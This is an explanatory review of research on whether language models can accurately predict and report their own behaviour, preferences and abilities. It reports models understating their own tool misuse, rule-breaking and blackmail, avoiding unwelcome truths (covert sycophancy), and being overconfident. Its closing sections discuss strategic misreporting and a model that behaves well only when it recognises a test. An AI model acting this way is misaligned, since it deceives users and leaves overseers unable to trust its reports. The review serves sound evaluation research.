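People who chose between rental homes could say fairly accurately how much each attribute had counted. Plunkett and colleagues tried the same method on language models in 2025. According to Singh and colleagues, Plunkett's group fine-tuned models to make decisions using randomly generated weights, then asked the models what the weights were, and the models reported them accurately. Since the weights were random, a model could not have guessed them from what people usually care about.

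Plunkett and colleagues accept that the models might have stored facts about themselves during training instead of observing each decision as they made it. The renters may also have relied partly on what they already knew about themselves.

A more direct way to test a claim about causes is to change the supposed cause. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, describe a school mathematics problem that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both answered correctly, with 623. When the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini in all ten. Both answered no when asked whether the statement would change their answer. This is one problem chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such models are wrong about themselves.

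The researchers built a test with nine kinds of question and scored each model against a rule based only on the model's usual behavior. If edits change a model's answer 5% of the time, it can be right 95% of the time by always predicting "no change", so it gets no credit for doing that. By this standard the models had some skill but were far from perfect, and the most capable ones weren't always the best. On questions about whether an edit would change the answer, some smaller models had more skill than several stronger ones.

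The mistakes often look sensible. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its solution to a programming problem would use one of a list of standard functions, because calling "max" was the usual way to solve it. Only one of its five solutions did. Its score for this prediction was

1 − (0.92 − 0.20)² ≈ 0.48

Five solutions is a small sample, but if the true rate of using one of the functions had been 92%, a count this low would occur in only about one in 5,000 such samples. The model seems to have described how a typical programmer would solve the problem, much as Nisbett and Wilson's participants relied on common sense.

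Zeng and colleagues then rewarded three smaller open models for accurate answers about themselves, using examples from about 100 other collections of questions. All three improved on the test, and practice on one kind of question often helped with others. But the improvement didn't consistently depend on a model predicting itself. Qwen, the stronger of two models they compared, could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. In another pair, though, Qwen and an open model from OpenAI each had an advantage in predicting itself on one kind of question.

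In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for causes of models' behaviour that nobody had planted. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, many of them from real conversations, and had another model look for odd behaviour and test possible explanations by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma was explaining a program that contained the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it said that randomNum(10, 2) would return a number from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. With "max" and "min" renamed "a" and "b", it made the mistake in one of 30 responses. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic.

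The researchers trained two Qwen models to say whether such an edit would change their behaviour. Both improved a good deal, including on prompts from a different source, and became about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversation. To test for privileged access, the researchers trained a small Qwen model and a small Llama model on facts about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

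Tools that read a model's activations didn't help an outside predictor either. They often picked out the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely indicated that the feature had caused the behaviour. That information may be missing from the activations, or the tools may not be good enough to find it.

Binder's models had an advantage when they predicted a short answer but not when they predicted whether a follow-up question would change it. The later studies mostly asked about changes too. Self-simulation could explain the difference, because a model predicting whether an edit matters has to work out two responses, often long ones, and compare them. However, Karvonen and colleagues note that another group did find a self-advantage when models reported whether a planted hint had affected their answers.

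Being able to answer yes or no about a particular edit is also different from being able to volunteer a reason. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to give explanations in their own words. These explanations helped weak models predict what an edit would do, but misled strong models with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers test whether this reasoning includes the real reason for an answer by adding a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)", to a multiple-choice question. If the model chooses B only when the hint is present, the hint changed its answer, and the researchers can check whether the written reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues reported in 2023 that it doesn't always. Training can make models acknowledge hints more reliably, but the benefit may be narrow. Karvonen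 and colleagues cite a method that improved results by 35 points with planted hints but by only 2 points on more general questions. In their own work with reasoning models, they found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the written reasoning.

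## What language models say they would do, compared with what they do

An airline that wants a language model to handle its bookings might ask the model how often it would break the rules for an insistent customer. An accurate answer would have to cover thousands of future conversations. Binder's models may have predicted a short answer by working it out internally, but a model can't work out thousands of long conversations before giving a one-line reply. It would need knowledge of how it tends to behave, but it normally has no record of its earlier conversations to learn this from.

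### Asking about "you" and about AI agents in general

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared what models said they would do with what they did on nine tests. Seven covered demographic bias, accuracy on exam questions, giving way to a user who disagrees, exploiting a badly designed marking scheme, misusing tools under pressure, lying under pressure, and acts such as blackmail in invented company scenarios. The other two used a simulated airline service desk. One counted forbidden changes to bookings, and the other counted how often the model passed the customer to a human. The researchers tested six small or medium-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning before answering, for a total of twelve versions of nine models.

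To test how well a model could predict when it would give way to a user, researchers had it answer exam questions in many subjects. Whenever it was right, the user insisted on a different answer, and the researchers recorded how often the model abandoned the correct one. For example, it might do so 40% of the time in law and 10% in mathematics. They then asked it to predict its rate for each subject and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. The correlation measures how well the model can tell which subjects it gives way in more often, not whether its predictions are too high or too low overall, so a model that predicts 0% for every subject scores zero.

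| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, after seeing the items | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the items | 0.35 |
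| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Seeing the items helped. Asking about "you" made no clear difference, since the gap between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance.

The 0.35 makes the models look worse than they were, because it comes from averaging several models' answers, which removes some of the random error in each. A fairer comparison uses one model's answers at a time. These correlated 0.27 with that model's own behaviour and 0.25 with the behaviour of other models. If the answers reflected knowledge of the model's own habits, the first correlation should have been much higher than the second.

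These correlations need a benchmark, because the measured rates are themselves inexact. Suppose a model gives way 30% of the time on average, and its true rates in different subjects typically differ from that average by 10 points. If the researchers ask 20 questions per subject, chance will typically move each measured rate by about another 10 points:

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 20) ≈ 0.10

About half of the variation in the measured rates is then noise, and even perfect predictions of the true rates would correlate with the measured rates at only about √0.5, or 0.71. Blandfort and Pawar call this limit the noise ceiling. They estimated it for each model on each test and dropped cases where it was below 0.71 or the model always behaved the same way. In a typical remaining case, a model that had seen the items reached 27% of its ceiling.

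A poor result also means little if there was nothing about the individual model to know. All the models find some exam subjects hard, so a model could predict its marks there from general knowledge. To estimate how much of the measurable variation was particular to one model, the researchers used

1 − (correlation with other models' average behaviour / noise ceiling)²

This came to about 4% for exam accuracy and 97% for breaking the airline's rules, so the airline test left the most room for self-knowledge. It was also hard to do well on, because a model had to predict a long exchange with a customer from only the opening of each case. The correlations were based on just seven tasks.

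The test of demographic bias is more informative because each decision took a single answer, so the model had all the relevant information, and about three-quarters of the variation was specific to the individual model. Even so, the model's predictions about itself had the same correlation with its behaviour, 0.26, as its predictions about AI agents in general.

When models read a sample of measured rates and predicted the rest, they also did no better with their own records than with other models' records. The more capable models had no clear advantage in predicting themselves, though the study was too small to rule out a modest one.

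Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models have learned a shared picture of AI assistants from text about them, and describe that picture when asked about themselves. Their results fit this well. One result could reflect a little self-knowledge: predictions that models made after seeing the items added slightly to a forecast based on other models' behaviour, with a correlation of 0.12 after controlling for that forecast. But this could also happen if a model interpreted the items in a way that the other models' average didn't capture.

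### A lower figure for oneself

On the six tests where a high rate meant bad behaviour, models estimated rates for themselves that averaged 15 points lower than their estimates for AI agents in general. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, their estimates for themselves were 7 points higher. The students who expected to buy more daffodils than their peers showed the same self-flattering bias.

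The 15 points are a gap between two answers, so they don't show which answer was closer to the truth. On misusing tools, the models' figures for themselves were 42 points too low, and their figures for AI agents in general were 35 points too low. On exploiting the marking scheme, they were only 2 points too low about themselves and 31 points too high about AI agents in general. Over all nine tests, the general question removed much of the average bias, but the typical size of an error hardly changed, at 27 points instead of 25. Blandfort and Pawar recommend the general question where nobody can measure the behaviour directly. That seems reasonable for an estimate across many tests, but it could mislead somebody interested in only one. (They added the comparison after seeing the test results, so it is less secure than the claims they had fixed in advance.)

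The word "you" also changed the kind of answer models gave. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72% of their answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49% of their answers to the same questions about a typical assistant. Where the two answers differed most, a model would say "I would not" about itself but estimate a frequency for a typical assistant. The first answer resembled a statement of intention, like the shopper's list in Anscombe's example, and the second a description of behaviour, like the detective's list.

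If a model's "I would not" expresses a decision, the model has little chance of carrying it out. Ruth can remember on Saturday that she decided on Monday to go to the party, but a model that decides in one conversation to resist pressure carries nothing from that conversation into the next. Its answer can predict its behaviour well only if whatever produced the answer also shapes what it does in other conversations.

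### Describing a tendency learned in training

Researchers can give a model a tendency and then ask the model to describe it. Jan Betley and colleagues did this in 2025, and the title of their paper says that models "are aware of their learned behaviors". An advantage of this design is that the researchers know which tendency they tried to create, but it provides weaker evidence about tendencies that nobody planned. If training makes a model choose cautious options, it may also make words such as "careful" more likely in anything the model writes, including a description of itself.

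Blandfort and Pawar tried a related method, using a set of questions from Anthropic written by language models. To claim a particular behaviour, a model sometimes has to answer "yes" and sometimes "no". Some models lean towards "yes" whatever the question means, and how strongly they do so varies a good deal between models. The researchers fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own earlier answers, then tested them on 40 categories of question left out of the training.

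All four models got much better at predicting their own lean after fine-tuning. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.93 for Llama and from −0.17 to 0.72 for DeepSeek. But fine-tuning changes the same weights that produce a model's ordinary answers, so it also changed the behaviour the models were learning to predict. After training, Qwen's predictions correlated 0.95 with its old behaviour and 0.85 with its new behaviour, so they partly described how it behaved before training. Blandfort and Pawar say this is also true of Llama, whose behaviour changed most. But Llama's predictions fitted its new behaviour better than its old (0.93 and 0.74), so its behaviour may have moved towards its predictions.

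Ruth's friend could allow for the effect of his forecast by finding a figure that would still be correct after she heard it. A researcher could try something similar by measuring a model's behaviour again after training, retraining the model on the new behaviour, and repeating until its predictions matched what it did. Gemma nearly reached that point after one round, because its lean moved by only 5 points on average.

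Training can also make a model easier for anyone to predict. After fine-tuning, the correlation between Gemma's reports about its demographic bias and its behaviour rose by 0.41. But the correlation between other models' average behaviour and Gemma's also rose, by 0.12. Those models hadn't changed, so Gemma had become more typical. The remaining improvement of 0.29 might be self-knowledge, but similar gains didn't appear consistently on the other tests.

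Training models to predict single answers did not help them describe their general tendencies. When Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder's kind of training on Llama, its accuracy at predicting features of its next response rose from 46% to 74%, but the average correlation for its reports of general tendencies only rose from 0.18 to 0.19. They tentatively suggest that a model can learn to report its next response because it has to work that response out anyway. How often it gives way across hundreds of conversations may not be represented anywhere inside it while it answers one question. In that case, training can only teach it to recite that rate as a fact, which won't help it describe a different tendency.

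### Preferences that predict advice

Evidence about preferences is more favourable to self-reports. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models from two unnamed companies to choose between every pair of 72 potential donation recipients, and used the choices to rank each model's stated preferences. In separate conversations, they asked the models which of two recipients a user should give money to. Rankings based on these recommendations matched the stated preferences almost perfectly, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. The correlations were between 0.80 and 0.91 when the models recommended how to divide $100,000 among 36 of the recipients.

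These two questions are very similar. Someone who says she prefers one restaurant to another will usually recommend it too, which doesn't show much skill at self-prediction. To reduce refusals, the researchers also told the models that they understood the decision was subjective, and they acknowledge that this may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

The more demanding test was whether preferences affected behaviour other than choosing a recipient. The researchers told the models that correct answers to reading questions would win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when helping recipients they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern and two showed no clear relationship. On longer tasks that required tools, the researchers found no effect of preference.

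Slama and colleagues didn't check whether one model's preferences could predict another model's advice. If most models favour the same charities, another model's ranking might predict a model's advice nearly as well as its own ranking does. Blandfort and Pawar criticise earlier studies of stated preferences for omitting this kind of comparison.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) also separates consistent choices from motives. It covers seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, which chose between pairs of outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. A single ranking for each model and subject correctly predicted about 94% of the choices that the researchers had set aside, but these preferences did not work as incentives. According to a forum post, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, models in such tests have ranked the lives of people from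 some countries or religions well above others, which would be alarming if it affected how they treated users.

A consistent ranking therefore doesn't establish that a model has a goal. It shows that the model answers one kind of question consistently.

### Letting a model say "it depends"

Just as studies of people compare stated expectations with revealed ones, researchers compare the values a language model says it ranks highest with the values its choices in particular situations seem to favour. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) found that the size of the gap between the two depends heavily on which answers the model is allowed to give.

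Researchers tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. They measured stated preferences by asking each model to compare two values in the abstract, and revealed preferences by asking it to choose what to do in 3,000 detailed dilemmas in which values conflicted. When models had to pick a side in both tests, the correlation between the two rankings of values varied widely and was only about 0.2 for the largest Llama 3.1 model.

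The researchers then let models answer "Depends" or "Equal Preference" to the abstract questions, and left those answers out of the ranking. The correlation for the same Llama model rose to about 0.7, although its choices in the dilemmas hadn't changed. If a model has no view on whether privacy matters more than creativity, forcing it to answer adds noise to its ranking. Manski criticized yes-or-no surveys for a similar reason.

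Allowing the same answers in the dilemmas had the opposite effect. Many models then chose so rarely that the researchers had few choices to rank, and correlations fell to around zero or below. These low correlations don't show that the models misdescribed their values. A model that answers "it depends" both about honesty in general and about a particular lie is consistent, but a correlation between rankings doesn't measure this consistency.

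Mahajan and colleagues also put a model's stated ranking of values into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This helped a few models and made many worse, including the Claude models they tested, though it should have helped if models acted against their stated values only for lack of a reminder. Recalling their voting record didn't help voters predict their own behavior either.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

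Mahajan's dilemmas show only what a model says it would do in a story. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, make the same objection to an earlier study that asked models whether they would redirect a runaway trolley. They instead offered pairs of tasks to 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4, and required each model to name its choice and then start work on it.

In one experiment, a model could do a shorter or a longer version of the same task. Models were more inclined to choose the short version when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. In another, they chose which of two questions to answer. Nearly all the models preferred questions that the researchers had designed to produce the kind of text models write when they may write anything. They avoided questions whose honest answer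 the user wouldn't want to hear. On the researchers' scale, the penalty for such a question was 310 points, which means that a model would choose an otherwise identical question without an unwelcome answer about 86% of the time:

1 / (1 + 10^(−310/400)) ≈ 0.86

Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because a user who sees only the answers wouldn't notice which questions the model avoids. The study didn't compare these choices with what models say when asked whether they avoid unwelcome truths, but someone could use them to test such self-reports.

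Having to do the task makes the choice less hypothetical, but it may not give a model a reason to choose carefully. A person who chooses 160 sums over 80 has to work through them all. It is unclear whether the work is any comparable burden to a model, which may name whichever option its training makes more likely, uninfluenced by the prospect of doing the work. Several models also strongly tended to pick the first or the second option regardless of content, and the researchers had to correct for this statistically.

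Anthropic has published tests of this kind in its system cards, which are documents describing a model and its testing. According to Wang and colleagues, the 2025 card for Claude 4 and the 2026 cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos report revealed preferences along five dimensions: how helpful, harmful, difficult and urgent a task is, and how much independence it allows. These cards cover only Claude models, so they can't show whether a preference is particular to Claude or common to most assistants.

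A model's choices also depend on the character it is playing. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* describes a pattern in the activations of two open models, Gemma and Qwen, that predicts which task each model will choose and tracks its preferences as they change across prompts and situations. A model acting as a polite assistant may therefore describe its choices in that role accurately but be wrong about what it would do after a customer asks it to play a ruthless negotiator.

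Researchers can infer a model's preferences from its choices only if they know what the model expected, as in the ultimatum game. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for its probabilities as well as its decision, then work out how bad each possible error would have to be for the decision to make sense. If a model puts a patient's chance of cancer at 10% and recommends surgery, it apparently considers a missed cancer at least nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation. The method depends on the stated probabilities being the ones that guided the decision, and Wolff and Folli's work suggests that this may not be true even of people.

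*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether preferences inferred from direct questions carry over to games. It looks only at the last round of each game, when a player no longer has to consider later rounds. Predictions based on the inferred preferences were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would win for itself. Errors about the partner's winnings and the environment varied by game and model.

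### Forecasting success at a task

A model can also be wrong about what it can do. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks, and separately had them try the tasks. The researchers switched off the models' hidden reasoning so that they wouldn't solve a task before giving their estimate.

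Every model was overconfident, but most tended to give higher chances of success to the tasks they went on to solve. More capable models generally weren't better at distinguishing these tasks from the ones they failed, although the newer Claude models were less overconfident than the older ones.

In a second experiment, a model received nine work contracts one after another. It could decline a contract, or accept it and gain $1 for success or lose $1 for failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. A model that estimates its chance at 80% expects to make

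0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $1 = $0.60

on a contract, so it should accept. But if it accepts everything, it will make nothing on average, whereas a model with perfect foresight would make 50 cents per contract offered.

GPT 4.1 kept accepting contracts despite its failures, and its profits stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half and earned more, though its stated chances of success fell only a little. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as a strong dislike of risk. Sonnet may instead have acted on a lower estimate than the one it stated, as investors may do when they report high expected returns but hold few shares. The contracts can't separate these explanations, because either one could lead a model to give a 70% chance of success and still decline.

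In the third experiment, ten models worked through longer programming tasks and made a new forecast after each step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT 4o became much less overconfident.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) obtained forecasts on 100 harder programming tasks by giving a second copy of the same model the work so far and asking how likely the attempt was to succeed.

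| Model | Actually succeeded | Forecast a quarter of the way | Halfway | Three-quarters | After reviewing the finished work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

In Kaddour's study, the copy's confidence fell as the work progressed, then jumped when it saw a finished solution. Forecasts fell about as much for attempts that succeeded as for attempts that failed, so the fall is not evidence of growing realism. Stopping work whenever confidence dropped would have ended good and bad attempts alike. The opposite trend in Barkan's Sonnet models may have arisen because those models were judging their own work as they did it, while Kaddour's copies were judging unfinished work by another instance of the same model.

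Asking the reviewing copy to look for bugs reduced its overconfidence. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line change an 85% chance of being right, but the change failed. A reviewer told to find problems noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new information, and gave the change a 25% chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered confidence in good and bad solutions equally, so subtracting a fixed amount from its forecasts would have worked as well. Claude and Gemini seemed to get better at telling good solutions from bad ones, but with 100 tasks this could be chance.

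Researchers have also tried to train better forecasts. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, worked mainly with Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, on simulated household chores, text adventures and online shopping. At each step the model stated the chance, *c*, that it would eventually complete the task. With *Y* equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure, part of its reward was

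1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

Like the payment rule in Nyarko and Schotter's game, this encourages honest forecasts.

Training made the model's confidence a better guide to whether an attempt would succeed. Hathidara paired steps from successful attempts with steps from failed ones and calculated how often the model had been more confident at the step from the successful attempt. Guessing would give 50%. On recorded attempts, the figure rose from 46% to 85% for the shopping tasks and from 52% to 68% for household chores. But a simple rule that used only how far the attempt had gone and how much the model had written scored 80% and 79%, respectively, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning that long attempts tend to fail.

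When Hathidara trained the model on live household tasks, he could compare several attempts at the same task. Most of the improvement came from predicting at the outset which tasks were too hard. The model was much worse at predicting which of its attempts at the same task would succeed. An observer who had watched the model try similar tasks could also learn which ones were too hard for it, so this ability would count as privileged access only if the model predicted better than the observer.

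The models in these results are no longer the newest. Overconfidence was milder in Blandfort and Pawar's test of exam accuracy, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. Across the twelve versions, models underestimated their accuracy by 8 points when they saw only a description of the exam and overestimated it by 7 when they saw the questions. But exam questions are very different from a programming task with dozens of steps, so newer models may still be badly overconfident about such tasks.

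### Telling ignorance from misreporting

A model that says it would never misuse a tool, and then does, may not have known that it would. It may instead contain information that would have produced a more accurate answer, but give a different one. The misreporting is strategic if the false answer serves some purpose, such as passing a safety test. Training could also have given the model a fixed habit of denying bad behaviour, with no purpose behind the particular denial. In all three cases the model predicts that it will never misuse the tool, so the prediction alone can't distinguish between them.

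Careless or random answers are an unlikely explanation, because Blandfort and Pawar got much the same predictions when they asked again. They also borrowed a survey method designed for embarrassing questions. Suppose one group sees a list of four harmless acts and says only how many they have done, and the average is 2.1. A second group sees the same list with shoplifting added, and their average is 2.4. The difference suggests that about 30% of the second group have shoplifted, although nobody has admitted it. When the researchers used such lists with the six smaller models, the results did not correlate with behaviour on four of the tests. If the models had been hiding accurate self-knowledge to avoid an admission, the method should have revealed some of it.

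Other methods occasionally worked. Asking in slang, and remarking that models do this all the time, led Llama 4 Maverick to admit to some misuse of tools, and its admissions correlated 0.47 with its behaviour. Other models answered the same wording with flat denials or noise. Because the researchers tried so many wordings and models, this one success could be luck, although it held up when they repeated it.

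There is better evidence that some answers depend on how bad the behaviour sounds. When the researchers explained that exploiting the marking scheme meant picking a wrong answer for points, Gemini's average prediction for itself fell from 75% to zero, so the extra information made its answer less useful. On misuse of tools, models that had seen the exact items predicted their own behaviour far better when asked about AI agents in general (a correlation of 0.43) than when asked about themselves (0.06). They evidently had relevant knowledge about AI agents that they didn't apply to themselves, but this doesn't show that they knew anything particular about their own behaviour and concealed it.

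In Slama's study, all five models refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked low. One model gave neutrality as its reason in about nine out of ten refusals, regardless of the recipient. Its refusals weren't neutral, but it may have been unable to detect this, just as the shoppers didn't know that position affected their choice of stockings.

Penalties for being wrong can help expose false reports, as they did with partisan survey answers. In Barkan's contracts, models lost money by overstating their abilities, and their decisions were broadly consistent with the chances of success they stated. GPT 4.1 behaved as though it really was overconfident. But the money was imaginary, and a model's tendency to present itself as capable could also have led it to accept the contracts.

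None of these tests would catch a model that misreported its behaviour and also recognised when researchers were measuring it. Such a model could say it would follow the airline's rules, follow them throughout the test, and break them with real customers. Its report would match its measured behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that they couldn't detect this. They also acknowledge that some of the most capable models never misbehaved on certain tests, which might mean that those models are safe or that they noticed the test.

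One proposed test is to examine an open model's activations while it answers, to see whether they contain its actual rate of bad behaviour. If a simple statistical tool could read the rate from the activations while the model answered "never", ignorance would be a poor explanation for that answer. If the tool couldn't find the rate, the result would be harder to interpret, because the information might be present in a form the tool couldn't read.
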